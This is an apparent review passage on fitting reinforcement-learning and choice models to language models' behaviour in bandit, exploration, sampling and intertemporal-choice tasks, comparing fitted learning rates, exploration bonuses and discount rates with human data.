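The evidence that the asymmetry vanishes completely when the model learns from the other player is weaker than the evidence that it exists for the model's own choices. Each run contained 240 of the model's own choices, so a fourth learning rate had to raise the log-likelihood by about 2.7 for the BIC to favor including it. A mild asymmetry in learning from the other player could easily raise it by less. Still, the result is a reason not to apply a fitted α⁻ too widely, because an agent that discounts losses from its own choices may treat the same losses quite differently when it reads them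 in somebody else's records.

### Whether the asymmetry is a mistake

In earlier simulations that Schubert and colleagues cite, optimistic learning, which means learning more from wins than from losses, worked best when rewards were rare. Pessimistic learning, the reverse, worked best when they were common. The long-run formula shows why. If two machines win with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, a learner with rates of 0.87 for wins and 0.10 for losses values them at about 0.49 and 0.85. The gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.36, which makes the better machine easier to pick. If they win with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, the values are about 0.93 and 0.99, and the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.06. With the two rates swapped, the gap is about 0.06 for the first pair of machines and 0.36 for the second.

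Those simulations included only learners that follow the update rule. To include others, Schubert and colleagues used meta-reinforcement learning, the method used to train the frozen recurrent network that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick studied in 2018. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on thousands of bandit problems whose win probabilities were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then they froze the weights and ran the networks through the same three tasks.

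The trained networks earned more than both the language model and people, and they showed the same three patterns: a higher α⁺ for chosen machines, a higher α⁻ for unchosen ones, and no asymmetry for choices made for them. In theory, this kind of training leads to a nearly optimal strategy for these problems. Schubert and colleagues conclude that asymmetric updating is rational in these tasks, but they leave open whether language models also do it where it is harmful.

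I think the networks support a narrower conclusion, because an optimal player's beliefs are symmetric here. 

With win probabilities drawn this way, the best estimate for a machine after n outcomes moves by 1/(n + 3) of the next prediction error, whether the next outcome is a win or a loss, so the fitted asymmetry must come from something else. One likely source is that early wins, which lead a player to stay with a machine, change the estimate for that machine a lot, while later losses change it very little. A model with constant learning rates can capture this only by making α⁺ larger than α⁻.

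The training objective may also have contributed. It multiplied a reward's weight by 0.8 for each step of delay, so a reward ten visits away counted about a tenth as much as an immediate one. That gives a player less reason to keep testing the other machine. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process could produce the pattern. One candidate is a habit of repeating choices, since *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* notes that asymmetric rates can have similar effects.

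### Absolute and relative reward

Before an agent can learn from an outcome, it has to judge how good that outcome was. A payoff of $18 may look like a success if the other machine paid $15 and a failure if it paid $21. Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, measured this tendency with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

v = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

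The absolute value rescales the payoff so that the lowest payoff seen so far in the task is 0 and the highest is 1. The relative value does the same using only the payoffs from the current trial, so with two machines the better payoff becomes 1 and the worse becomes 0. The result, v, then replaces r in the update rule. The agent learns only from the size of the payoff when ω = 0, and only from which machine did better when ω = 1.

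One of the tasks, which had eight machines in four fixed pairs, shows how an observer can estimate ω. The average payoffs in the pairs were $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Choices within these pairs reveal little about ω, because the machine with the higher absolute value also has the higher relative value. After training, the researchers therefore offered every possible pair of machines, without further feedback. An agent that had learned absolute values would choose the $21 machine over the $18 one. But the $18 machine had usually paid more than its original partner, while the $21 machine had usually paid less. An agent with ω above 0.125 would therefore come to value the $18 machine more, ignoring the small random variation in payoffs.

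Hayes and colleagues adapted five such tasks from experiments with people and ran them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all at temperature 0. They used two prompts, one that listed each round's payoffs neutrally and another that added explicit comparisons between them. They ran each combination of task, model and prompt 30 times, for a total of 1,200 runs.

In the task with the four dollar pairs, a perfect player would choose the machine with the higher relative value in 62.5 percent of the test choices. The language models did so in 72 percent with the neutral prompt and 93 percent with the comparisons. The models exceeded the perfect player's rate in two of the five tasks with the neutral prompt and in four with the comparisons. This measure could hardly have shown a bias in the remaining task, because the perfect player's rate there was 97 percent.

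The comparisons raised average accuracy from 74.6 to 81.5 percent during training but lowered it from 77.1 to 73.4 percent in the test with new pairs. Knowing which machine won each round makes it easier to choose within a familiar pair, but it is much less useful than knowing the amounts when the pair is new. The pattern did not hold for every model. GPT-4 was already close to perfect by the end of training in four tasks and gained nothing in those tasks, while Llama 2 did slightly better in the test with the comparisons.

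In another task, one machine always paid $26, and its partner paid $27 four times out of five and $12 otherwise. The partner usually paid more in a given round but averaged only $24. The language models tended to favor machines that usually paid more than their partners, as people sometimes do. The relative value in this experiment therefore reflects how often a machine paid more than its partner, more than it reflects the difference in their average payouts.

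Hayes and colleagues fitted and compared eight models, one for each combination of absolute or partly relative reward, one or two learning rates, and one or two inverse temperatures (β). Models with two learning rates had a confirmatory and a disconfirmatory rate, and models with two inverse temperatures had one for training and one for testing. All eight included a preference for the machine that the prompt listed first. This preference was large enough that the language models would pick the first of two equally valued machines about 76 percent of the time.

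Models with relative reward fitted best more often in every task but one. The average ω was 0.131 with the neutral prompt and 0.264 with the comparisons. Hayes and colleagues pooled the 30 runs in each condition to estimate one set of parameters, rather than treating each run as a separate participant, so this difference is based on 20 pairs of estimates.

The confirmation bias also reappeared, with average learning rates of 0.483 for confirming outcomes and 0.166 for disconfirming ones under the neutral prompt. Confirmation bias can partly produce choices like those from relative encoding, because an agent that learns little from disconfirming outcomes keeps choosing the winner of each pair. A model with two learning rates and purely absolute rewards reproduced some of the bias in the test, but not its full size, which is the best reason to believe that ω measures something separate from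 confirmation bias.

Hayes and colleagues also ran the dollar-pair task on Gemma 7B, a model trained only to predict text. It chose the machine with the higher relative value 61 percent of the time with the neutral prompt, about as often as a perfect player would, and 91 percent of the time with the comparisons. Because Gemma had not been fine-tuned, fine-tuning cannot be the whole cause of the bias. Gemma's weights are public, so the researchers could also examine its last hidden layer. With the neutral prompt, the activity of 19 percent of the units tracked differences in absolute value, and that of 3 percent tracked differences in relative value. With the comparisons, the figures were 2 and 72 percent, so the change in wording altered what the network represented as well as what it chose.

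INCIA's *Humans and Rats* (2026), a notice from a research institute in Bordeaux, reports relative encoding in both species, so it is not unique to machines trained on human writing. The notice describes it as an efficient way to handle variable environments that also distorts choices.

### Refits with later models

The models in both 2024 papers are now several generations old. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) provide the most direct update on the asymmetry in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. They fitted separate learning rates for gains and losses to the choices of DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. Their task is also relevant to the question Schubert and colleagues left open, because an agent that ignores losses does poorly on it.

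In each run, the language model chose 250 times between two planets, and each choice returned a gain or a loss of 100 coins. The better planet gave a gain with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, though in some stretches both probabilities were 0.5. The odds changed once the agent had picked the target planet in at least seven of its last ten choices, or after 16 trials if it had not. The new odds followed either a fixed cycle or a random order. An agent that kept choosing one planet despite losses would therefore soon lose the good odds and then face a long stretch of bad ones.

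Wang and colleagues fitted two models. The simpler one had α⁺ and α⁻ for the chosen planet only. The other also assumed that the unchosen planet would have returned the opposite result, and updated its value by

V ← V + κα(−r − V)

where r is 1 for a gain and −1 for a loss, α is α⁺ after a gain and α⁻ after a loss, and κ sets the strength of this imagined feedback. The agent never saw what the other planet would have paid. What makes κ measurable is that the odds are usually mirror images, so an agent that has noticed this can learn about one planet from the other. In this second model, α⁺ and α⁻ become confirmatory and disconfirmatory rates. These are the estimates for the random order, alongside fits to human data from an earlier experiment:

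| Agent | α⁺, simple model | α⁻, simple model | α⁺, with κ | α⁻, with κ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.143 | 0.030 | 0.521 | 0.020 | 0.400 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.252 | 0.259 | 0.381 | 0.154 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.182 | 0.112 | 0.257 | 0.088 | 0.817 |
| People | 0.935 | 0.755 | 0.975 | 0.498 | 0.404 |

DeepSeek's asymmetry is strong in both models. Its α⁺ varies widely with the model and the schedule, but its α⁻ stays at 0.03 or below. It switched planets after about 4 percent of losses, compared with 21 percent for Gemini and GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for people. Its weak learning from losses persisted even in the fixed cycle, where it hurt performance. DeepSeek won 84 times out of 250 there, while choosing at random would have won 125 times on average.

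GPT-5.2 had a moderate asymmetry in both models. Gemini had none in the simple model but a clear one in the model with κ, where its confirmatory rate was 2.5 times its disconfirmatory rate, compared with 2.9 times for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 times for people. Whether Gemini is biased depends on which model describes it better, and Wang and colleagues do not report which one their comparison favored. They caution against treating the rates as psychological constants, since an agent may have a high rate in this task because it noticed that the odds had changed. The fall from 0.87 in 2024 also can't be read as a trend, because the task and fitting differed.

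Another 2025 paper, *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gives evidence against a general insensitivity to losses. It examined repeated choices in which some options occasionally produced a surprising result. People sometimes became more likely to switch to an option just after seeing it produce a rare large loss. None of the language models did this, and they tended to choose whichever option had produced the better latest outcome. An agent that consistently behaves this way has a high learning rate for disconfirming outcomes too, which is the opposite of the casino result. The 2024 asymmetry therefore still appears in some later models and tasks, but it no longer looks like a general property of learning from a prompt.

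There is less evidence on relative encoding. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025), a journal article, investigated it, but nobody seems to have refitted ω to models released since. An earlier experiment by the same researchers gives some reason to expect ω to differ in newer models. When they told language models to estimate each machine's expected payoff before choosing, the bias almost disappeared. Models that reason before they answer may take that step without instruction, so an estimate of ω from one-line answers could overstate their bias in ordinary use.

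## Estimating exploration and repetition

Suppose an agent chooses the slot machine that has paid less so far. It may be trying to learn more about a machine it has tried only once (directed exploration), choosing inconsistently (random exploration), or repeating its last choice (perseveration). A single choice can't distinguish these explanations, but they produce different patterns over many choices. Directed exploration favors little-known machines, random exploration causes most of its errors when the machines look about equally good, and perseveration favors the last machine chosen, regardless of what it paid.

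### A choice rule with a term for each

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, fitted a softmax rule with two additions. The probability of choosing machine k is proportional to

exp(β[Q(k) + φS(k) + ρL(k)])

Q(k) is the payoff the agent expects from machine k, and S(k) is its uncertainty about that payoff, measured as a standard deviation. L(k) is 1 for the machine chosen last and 0 for the others. The uncertainty bonus φ represents directed exploration, ρ represents perseveration, and a low β represents random exploration.

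Computing S requires a learning rule that tracks the uncertainty of its estimates. Zhang and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which works like the Rescorla-Wagner rule but sets the learning rate for each payoff to S²/(S² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of single payoffs. In one of their tasks, σ² is 10 and the machines' averages have a variance of 100. If the learner starts with these values, the first payoff from a machine moves its estimate 91 percent of the way to the outcome and cuts S from 10 to 3.0. The next payoff from the same machine moves the estimate only 48 percent of the way.

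The average estimates for people in this task were 0.44 for β and 1.08 for both φ and ρ. Suppose a person with these estimates has pulled machine A once and values it at 5 points, while machine B is untried and has an expected value of 0. A's 5-point lead grows by 1.1 because it was the last choice, but B gains 7.5 for its greater uncertainty, so the person picks B about 65 percent of the time. With the same β and no bonuses, the person would pick B only 10 percent of the time.

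The repetition term is hard to estimate because an agent with no habits still repeats choices that pay. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (Xie, 2026) simulated agents that chose among four machines with drifting payoffs. In one condition, the agents followed only learned values, except for a tenth of choices made at random. A fine-tuned Llama model given their past choices without the rewards still assigned the next choice a typical probability of 0.62, compared with 0.68 when it was also given the rewards and 0.25 for guessing. A high rate of repetition is therefore poor evidence of habit, and the failure to switch after losses that Wang and colleagues found in the planet task could come from habit or learned values. Estimating ρ requires trials on which the last machine chosen no longer looks best.

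Xie's random tenth is an example of a lapse rate, ε, the share of trials on which the agent ignores the values altogether:

p(k) = (1 − ε) × softmax probability + ε / number of options

Lapses cause errors even when one option is much better, while a low β causes them mostly when the options are close in value. An agent with a β of 0.5 picks the worse of two machines 27 percent of the time when they are 2 points apart, and about once in 22,000 choices when they are 20 points apart. An agent with a lapse rate of 10 percent errs at least 5 percent of the time, however far apart the machines are. If the fitted model has no lapse term, a few errors between machines that are far apart lower the estimate of β, and the agent looks noisier on close choices than it is. The rule that Zhang and colleagues fitted has no lapse term.

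### The horizon task

In an ordinary bandit task, a competent player soon pulls the better machine more often. The machine the player knows less about is then usually also the one that looks worse, so it is hard to tell whether the player chooses it to gain information or by mistake. The horizon task avoids this problem by dictating the first four choices of every game. In some games the player sees two payoffs from each machine, and in others one payoff from one machine and three from the other. The player then makes either one free choice or six. The task therefore varies what the player knows independently of how long that knowledge will stay useful.

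Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled data from 1,392 people who had done this task. They analyzed the first free choice, when players of short and long games have the same information. With their noise parameter converted to β, the standard model is

p(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ΔR + AΔI + B)))

ΔR is the difference between the average payoffs of machines a and b so far, and B is a preference for one side of the screen. ΔI is 1 if a is the less familiar machine, −1 if b is, and 0 if the player has seen both equally often. The information bonus A is measured in points, so if A is 5 and B is 0, the player is indifferent when the less familiar machine has averaged 5 points less than the other.

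In short games, the player has only one choice left and can't use what it learns, so a preference for the unfamiliar machine there isn't an attempt to improve later choices. Exploration is therefore measured by how behavior changes from short to long games. A rise in A indicates directed exploration, and a fall in β indicates random exploration. Luo and colleagues found both in people.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the extra noise in long games was actually noise, since β absorbs whatever the model fails to explain. They trained several kinds of neural network to predict the same choices. The standard model, fitted to each person separately, predicted 79.9 percent of first free choices in short games and 73.7 percent in long ones. Networks that knew which person was playing did better, averaging 81.9 and 75.9 percent, but the difference of about 6 points between short and long games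 remained. The difference also appeared in people's first games, so it didn't come from practice. They acknowledge that unmeasured influences such as gaze or boredom could explain some of it.

With a language model, resending the prompt for the first free choice can help show whether a low fitted β reflects random choice. If the answers don't vary, the low β means the choice model has missed something systematic.

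### A first survey of language models

*CogBench*, the first broad survey of this kind, applied ten behavioral measures from seven psychology experiments, including the horizon task, to 35 language models. The other six experiments covered confidence, planning, patience, risk, learning from wins and losses, and combining prior odds with new evidence. Every experiment except the one on patience also produced a performance score, so readers can compare how well a model performed with how it behaved.

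The researchers used a regression to estimate exploration. They measured directed exploration by the effect of the longer horizon on choice when players had unequal information. They measured random exploration by how much the longer horizon changed the influence of the payoff difference when players had equal information.

Six of the seven best-known models in the survey earned more than people in the horizon task; the exception was one of Google's models. The models also explored less than people, except for the chat version of Llama 2 70B, which had more random exploration. An agent will do well in this task without exploring if it simply chooses the machine with the higher average payoff so far. With the standard payoffs and two observations of each machine, that machine is the better one 84 percent of the time when the true averages are 8 points apart, and more often when they are further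 apart.

The survey also ran every model at a sampling temperature of 0, which partly explains the low scores for random exploration. Any random exploration it measured must have come from the models' sensitivity to details such as the exact payoffs or their order.

Committing early hurts performance more in other tasks. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), programs with simple explore-then-exploit strategies beat language models on every task and at every budget. When the goal was to find the highest point of a landscape, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, often settled on a local peak early and spent most of its remaining attempts nearby.

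### People and language models on the same bandits

Zhang and colleagues compared people and language models on two bandit tasks. In the simpler task, 45 people had played 20 games of ten rounds with two machines whose average payoffs stayed fixed. In the harder task, 31 people had played 300 rounds with four machines whose average payoffs drifted. The language models played 300 games of the first task and 15 of the second, with and without reasoning before each answer. The table gives average estimates for some of the language models and for UCB, a standard program that adds a bonus to machines it has rarely tried.

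| Agent | β, two machines | φ | ρ | β, four machines | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 5.45 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct answer | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.59 | 0.09 | −7.98 | 6.56 |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning aloud | 0.29 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.04 | −10.46 | 2.40 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 0.38 | 1.20 | 3.91 | 0.07 | −6.56 | 12.08 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.42 | 2.56 | 4.64 | 0.10 | −4.19 | −3.69 |
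| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 0.15 | 0.36 | 2.41 | 0.10 | −4.19 | 4.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.24 | 0.11 | −2.93 | −2.06 |
| UCB | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.06 | −9.98 | −2.49 |

With two machines, reasoning raised both β and φ in all five language models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without it. The fit also distinguished agents whose raw choices looked alike. People chose the machine with the better average so far 89 percent of the time, and GPT-4o mini without reasoning did so about 90 percent of the time. When people chose the other machine, it tended to be the less familiar one, but GPT-4o mini did not show this tendency.

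The repetition term, ρ, also affects the estimate of curiosity, φ. When Zhang and colleagues fitted people's choices in the four-machine task, φ was 0.88 with ρ but only 0.16 without it. Players are usually most certain about the machine they chose last, so without ρ, a habit of repeating choices looks like a dislike of uncertainty and lowers the estimate of φ.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the negative φ values that language models fail to explore effectively when payoffs drift. The UCB result is a reason to doubt that reading, because UCB has an uncertainty bonus written into its code and still gets a φ of about −10. In the choice model, uncertainty about a machine grows while nobody pulls it, because its payoffs may have changed. An agent that treats payoffs as fixed has little reason to go back to that machine, so its fitted φ is negative, as if it were avoiding uncertainty. The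 language models may also have treated payoffs as fixed. Like UCB, they tended to commit to a machine early, with a peak around round 50, and adjusted only later.

φ is also hard to interpret on its own because the choice rule multiplies it by β. When β is small, even a modest effect of uncertainty requires a large φ. Zhang and colleagues fitted the rule to a program that usually takes the best-looking machine and otherwise picks at random, with no uncertainty bonus. The fitted φ was −4.5 when the program picked at random 10 percent of the time, and 27 when it did so 90 percent of the time. The products βφ, which determine the effect on choices, were about −0.50 and 0.32, much closer to zero but still not zero. When GPT-4o mini reasoned aloud in the four-machine task, its φ fell from −8.0 to −10.5, as if it had become more averse to uncertainty. But its βφ went from −0.75 to −0.46, so uncertainty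 had less effect on its choices.

Zhang and colleagues checked that their method recovers known parameters. They simulated 100 players with parameters like those of people, and the fit returned an average φ of 0.872, where the true average was 0.879. This supports the estimates for people, but it doesn't test the region around −8, where the estimates for many of the language models fall, or what happens when an agent learns in some other way than the model assumes.

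Varying the sampling temperature of the models without built-in reasoning produced no systematic change in the estimates. If β mainly reflected the sampling of answers, doubling the temperature should have halved it. A fall from 0.21 to 0.10 would have been easy to see, since the estimate's standard deviation was 0.01. Much of what the fit treats as random exploration in these models is therefore probably behavior that the rule doesn't capture. Reasoning raised earnings considerably. In the four-machine task, people lost the least compared with always choosing the best machine, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came close when they reasoned.

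### Separating the search for evidence from its use

In a bandit task, each choice both earns a reward and provides information, so separating the two motives takes a lot of modeling. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar and colleagues designed a task that separates them. One of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time, and the others show red half the time. The player tests a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds, earning nothing, and is then scored only on which button it names as biased. In each round, the task hides up to three buttons at random. This helps distinguish belief from habit, because a player whose favorite is missing has to reveal which button it ranks next.

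The best possible strategy, found by exact calculation, succeeds in 68 percent of games on average, from 42 percent with two rounds to 83 percent with fifteen. It always tests the available button that is most likely to be biased. A red result multiplies that button's odds against any other button by 1.8, and a green result multiplies them by 0.2, so each test either strengthens the case for the button or quickly overturns it. Good sampling in this task therefore differs from directed exploration in the horizon task, and an agent that spreads its tests evenly over the buttons will do worse than one that keeps returning to the most likely button.

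Guiomar and colleagues split the gap between each agent's success rate and the best strategy's into two parts. Sampling loss is the best strategy's success rate minus the rate the agent would have reached by drawing the best conclusion from the evidence it gathered. Inference loss is that second rate minus the agent's actual rate. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5 gathered evidence good enough for 60.7 percent success but achieved 45.1 percent, an inference loss of 15.6 points. Its sampling loss was 7.3 points.

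Fifty people took part in a live competition, and 46 completed all 100 games. They succeeded about 61 percent of the time, with a sampling loss of 1.5 points and an inference loss of 5.8. The language models played at least 1,400 games in each condition. For the eight models tested at both low and high effort, extended reasoning cut inference loss by an average of 10.9 points and sampling loss by 3.0. With extended reasoning, the models drew better conclusions from their evidence than people did, with an average inference loss of 2.9 points, but their sampling loss was still 5.1. Every language model had a higher sampling loss than people, although for Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning the difference could have been due to chance.

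Bad sampling loses fewer points than bad inference, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable. With low effort, GPT-5 chose its tests almost without regard to the evidence and lost only 7.3 points as a result. But reasoning also improved inference more in proportion. Averaged over the eight models, it removed nearly four fifths of the inference loss and a little over a third of the sampling loss. Too little reasoning about which tests to choose doesn't explain the difference, at least in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens for each test and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

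### The parameters behind the losses

Guiomar and colleagues fitted one model to 38 agents: 36 combinations of language model and reasoning effort, the optimal strategy, and the 46 people pooled as if they were one player. It begins with the evidence for each button, h(k), built up from the results so far. During testing, each button gets a score, which a softmax turns into a probability:

m(n/T)h(k) + log ω(k) + γL(k) − θH(k)

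Here n is one plus the number of earlier rounds that produced a valid result, and T is the total number of rounds. The sampling gain m sets how strongly the evidence guides the next test. The weight ω(k) is a fixed preference for button k, and the inertia γ favors the button tested last. H(k) is 1 if the button is hidden, so θ measures how well the agent avoids unavailable choices. The final answer is modeled with separate preferences and a sharpness κ in place of m(n/T). Another parameter is the rate of missing or malformed answers, which keeps formatting errors from affecting the other estimates.

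With perfect memory, no fixed preferences and a κ of 1, the agent names each button with a probability equal to the probability that it is the biased one. If those probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the agent names the most likely button 60 percent of the time. Raising κ to 2 increases this to 86 percent.

Memory also has a parameter, written here as f for forgetting (Guiomar and colleagues call it β). If f is positive, a result from s rounds ago has a weight of exp(−fs), so older results count for less. If f is negative, early results keep their full weight and later ones count for less. If f is zero, all results count equally. The estimated f for people is 0.08, which in a 15-round game leaves the first result with a third of the weight of the last.

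| Agent | Sampling loss | Inference loss | f | m | γ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | 7.3 | 15.6 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 1.45 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5, extended | 6.4 | 1.9 | −0.01 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 2.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low effort | 7.4 | 22.8 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, extended | 4.6 | 2.2 | −0.06 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 1.74 |
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.08 | 1.74 | 0.06 | 1.71 |
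| Optimal strategy | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 3.76 | 0.65 | 10.51 |

The benefit of fitting a model is clearest when agents have similar scores. With low effort, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had almost equal sampling losses. According to the fit, GPT-5 barely used the evidence when choosing a test, and its inertia multiplied the odds of repeating the last button by more than four. It also estimated that Gemini used the evidence more but had a strong preference for button A, with a weight of 0.74 out of 1, and forgot older results. These explanations lead to different predictions. For example, shuffling the button labels should change which buttons Gemini tests far more than which ones GPT-5 repeats.

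The fit also helps explain why reasoning improved performance. In most of the eight models, reasoning raised κ, brought f closer to zero and reduced inertia. Even with extended reasoning, the sampling gain stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, less than half the value for people. The models had fairly accurate beliefs by the end of a game but didn't rely on them enough when deciding what to test. Centaur, which was trained on human choices, did not show the human pattern either. Both versions performed near chance, with κ below 0.1.

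Across the language models, κ accounts for 63 percent of the variation in inference loss, but some of this explanation is close to a restatement because both quantities largely measure how often the final answer departs from the best one. Distinguishing a low κ from a bad memory is more informative, since either can spoil the final answer. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b had an f of −2.34, which gives the second result about a tenth of the weight of the first.

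In one of its games, for example, button A had shown red in three of four tests after 15 rounds, and button C in five of seven. A was the better answer, with a probability of 44 percent to C's 29. At low effort, the agent's reasoning read, "We saw C twice both RED. So C likely biased," which described only the first two rounds. With extended reasoning, the agent listed every result, compared the proportions of red and chose A. The fitted model describes a different method, since comparing proportions would rank a button that had shown red in its only test above every other. An f near zero therefore means that the agent's answers resemble those of a player who weighs all the evidence equally, but the agent may reach them by a cruder method.

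The inertia estimates also need care, because the optimal strategy has no inertia, yet its fitted γ is 0.65, higher than that of most models with extended reasoning. The optimal strategy repeats many choices because it keeps testing the option that looks best so far, and the softmax fit evidently counted some of this repetition as inertia. The fitting procedure also didn't allow γ below 0.05, so the several models with exactly that value may have had no inertia or even a tendency to switch.

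Guiomar and colleagues found that, for all 38 agents, their fitted model predicted choices in new games better than the agent's own choice frequencies did. That baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the evidence. The model beat it comfortably even for Llama 3.3 70B, which hardly used the evidence in its final answers (κ = 0.07), so other terms in the model must have supplied much of the improvement. As a stricter test, the researchers simulated games from the fitted parameters and compared the losses with the real ones. The correlation across agents was 0.95 for inference loss and 0.75 for sampling loss, so the model describes how agents reach their final answers more reliably than how they choose their tests. In gpt-oss-20b, the researchers also compared the fitted beliefs with the network's internal activity.

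Refitting the simulated games generally recovered the parameters that had produced them, except for memory in agents that chose nearly at random. If an agent's choices hardly depend on the evidence, fitting a model to them can't show how the agent weighs old evidence against new. Apertus 70B, for example, has an f of −1.85, which would make it one of the most stubborn agents in the study. But its κ is 0.01, so its final answers would look almost the same with any value of f.

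## Estimating how steeply an agent discounts the future

Bandit tasks reveal little about patience because they reward each choice immediately. To measure patience, researchers ask an agent to choose between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount later, and vary the amounts and the wait. They use the choices to estimate how fast a reward loses value as the wait for it grows.

### Two formulas for a delayed reward

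Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same fraction of its value with every step of delay:

V = Aγ^D

A is the amount, D is the delay, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. The hyperbolic formula, which psychologists often prefer, is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where k is the discount rate, measured here per day. Someone with a k of 0.013, a typical value for healthy adults in the study described below, values $100 due in 100 days at about $43. At 0.0016, the estimate for several language models, the same $100 is worth about $86 now.

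An exponential discounter wants compound interest for waiting, while a hyperbolic discounter wants simple interest, so the extra money the hyperbolic discounter asks for grows in proportion to the wait. Even if they value a reward equally at one delay, they can value it very differently at a longer one. If both value $100 in 100 days at $43 today, the exponential discounter values $100 in 1,000 days at about 2 cents and the hyperbolic discounter at about $7.

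Hyperbolic discounters also change their minds as a reward gets closer. At a k of 0.013, a person takes $50 today over $100 in 100 days. If both payments move back by a year, they are worth $8.70 and $14.19 today, so the same person would rather wait for the $100. An exponential discounter never reverses in this way. People's choices usually look hyperbolic. *Impulsivity and Cigarette Smoking* (Bickel, Odum and Madden, 1999) compared the two formulas on the choices of smokers and nonsmokers, and the hyperbolic formula fitted better in 74 of 89 comparisons.

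### From choices to a discount curve

An indifference point is a pair of offers that the agent is equally likely to choose. If an agent is indifferent between $50 now and $60 in 40 days, its discount rate k is (60/50 − 1)/40, or 0.005. A hyperbolic discounter has the same k at every delay, so an experimenter needs to test several delays to check the hyperbolic formula.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the choices to estimate the delayed amount that the model valued the same as $1,000 now. If that amount is $2,500 at 12 months, the model values money a year away at 40 percent of its immediate value. The percentages for all the delays form a discount curve, to which they fitted both formulas.

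GPT-4o's discount curve was close to a hyperbola and far from an exponential. Larger models' discount curves fit a hyperbola better and an exponential worse. This trend covers only models with consistent discount curves, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded the rest.

The shape of the discount curve can't establish their conclusion that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbola falls more slowly than an exponential at long delays, but its overall steepness depends on k. For example, a perfectly hyperbolic agent with a k of 0.25 per day values $100 due in 100 days at less than $4.

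### The interest rate a model applies for a user

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. They tested each of 240 combinations of amount and delay 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repeats. The models explained their reasoning as they chose.

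For each delay, an agent that applies one fixed interest rate switches from never waiting to always waiting at a single amount. Fish and colleagues looked for the annual rate whose switching points came closest to the model's choices. The reliability score is 1 minus the distance that remains between those switching points and the choices, so a score of 1 means the model behaved exactly as if it used that rate.

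| Model | Overall rate | Reliability | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | 0.95 | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | 0.98 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | 0.95 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | 0.87 | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | 0.84 | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
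| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 0.80 | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% |

Newer models tended to be more reliable. A low score can result from noisy choices or from a model applying different discount rates to different delays. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored at least 0.89 at each delay but only 0.84 overall, partly because its discount rate for one month was so high.

A discount rate that falls as the delay grows could be a sign of hyperbolic discounting, but Fish and colleagues suggest that the models' choices may instead reflect the inconvenience of collecting money later. Gemini's pattern fits their suggestion better. With continuous compounding, a hyperbolic rate that starts at 24.8 percent for one month would still be near 24 percent at six months, but Gemini's rate had halved by then. A flat charge of $1 for any wait, plus simple interest of about 11 percent a year, matches the extra money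 Gemini required at all four delays to within a dollar. GPT-5's choices don't show which formula fits better, because at rates near 5 percent the two barely differ over five years.

In one of 20 trials, Gemini chose $100 now over $105 in a month, writing that the payer might default or the user might forget to claim the money. Unless the prompt rules out such risks, a fitted discount rate reflects them as well as impatience.

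### A questionnaire from addiction research

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues mainly investigated where a small model represents time preference, but they also gave language models the 27-item Monetary Choice Questionnaire. Each item offers a smaller amount today or a larger amount in 7 to 186 days. In the original study of the questionnaire, *Heroin addicts have higher discount rates for delayed rewards than non-drug-using controls* (1999), 56 heroin users discounted about twice as steeply as 60 controls. Participants had a one-in-six chance of receiving one of the rewards they chose.

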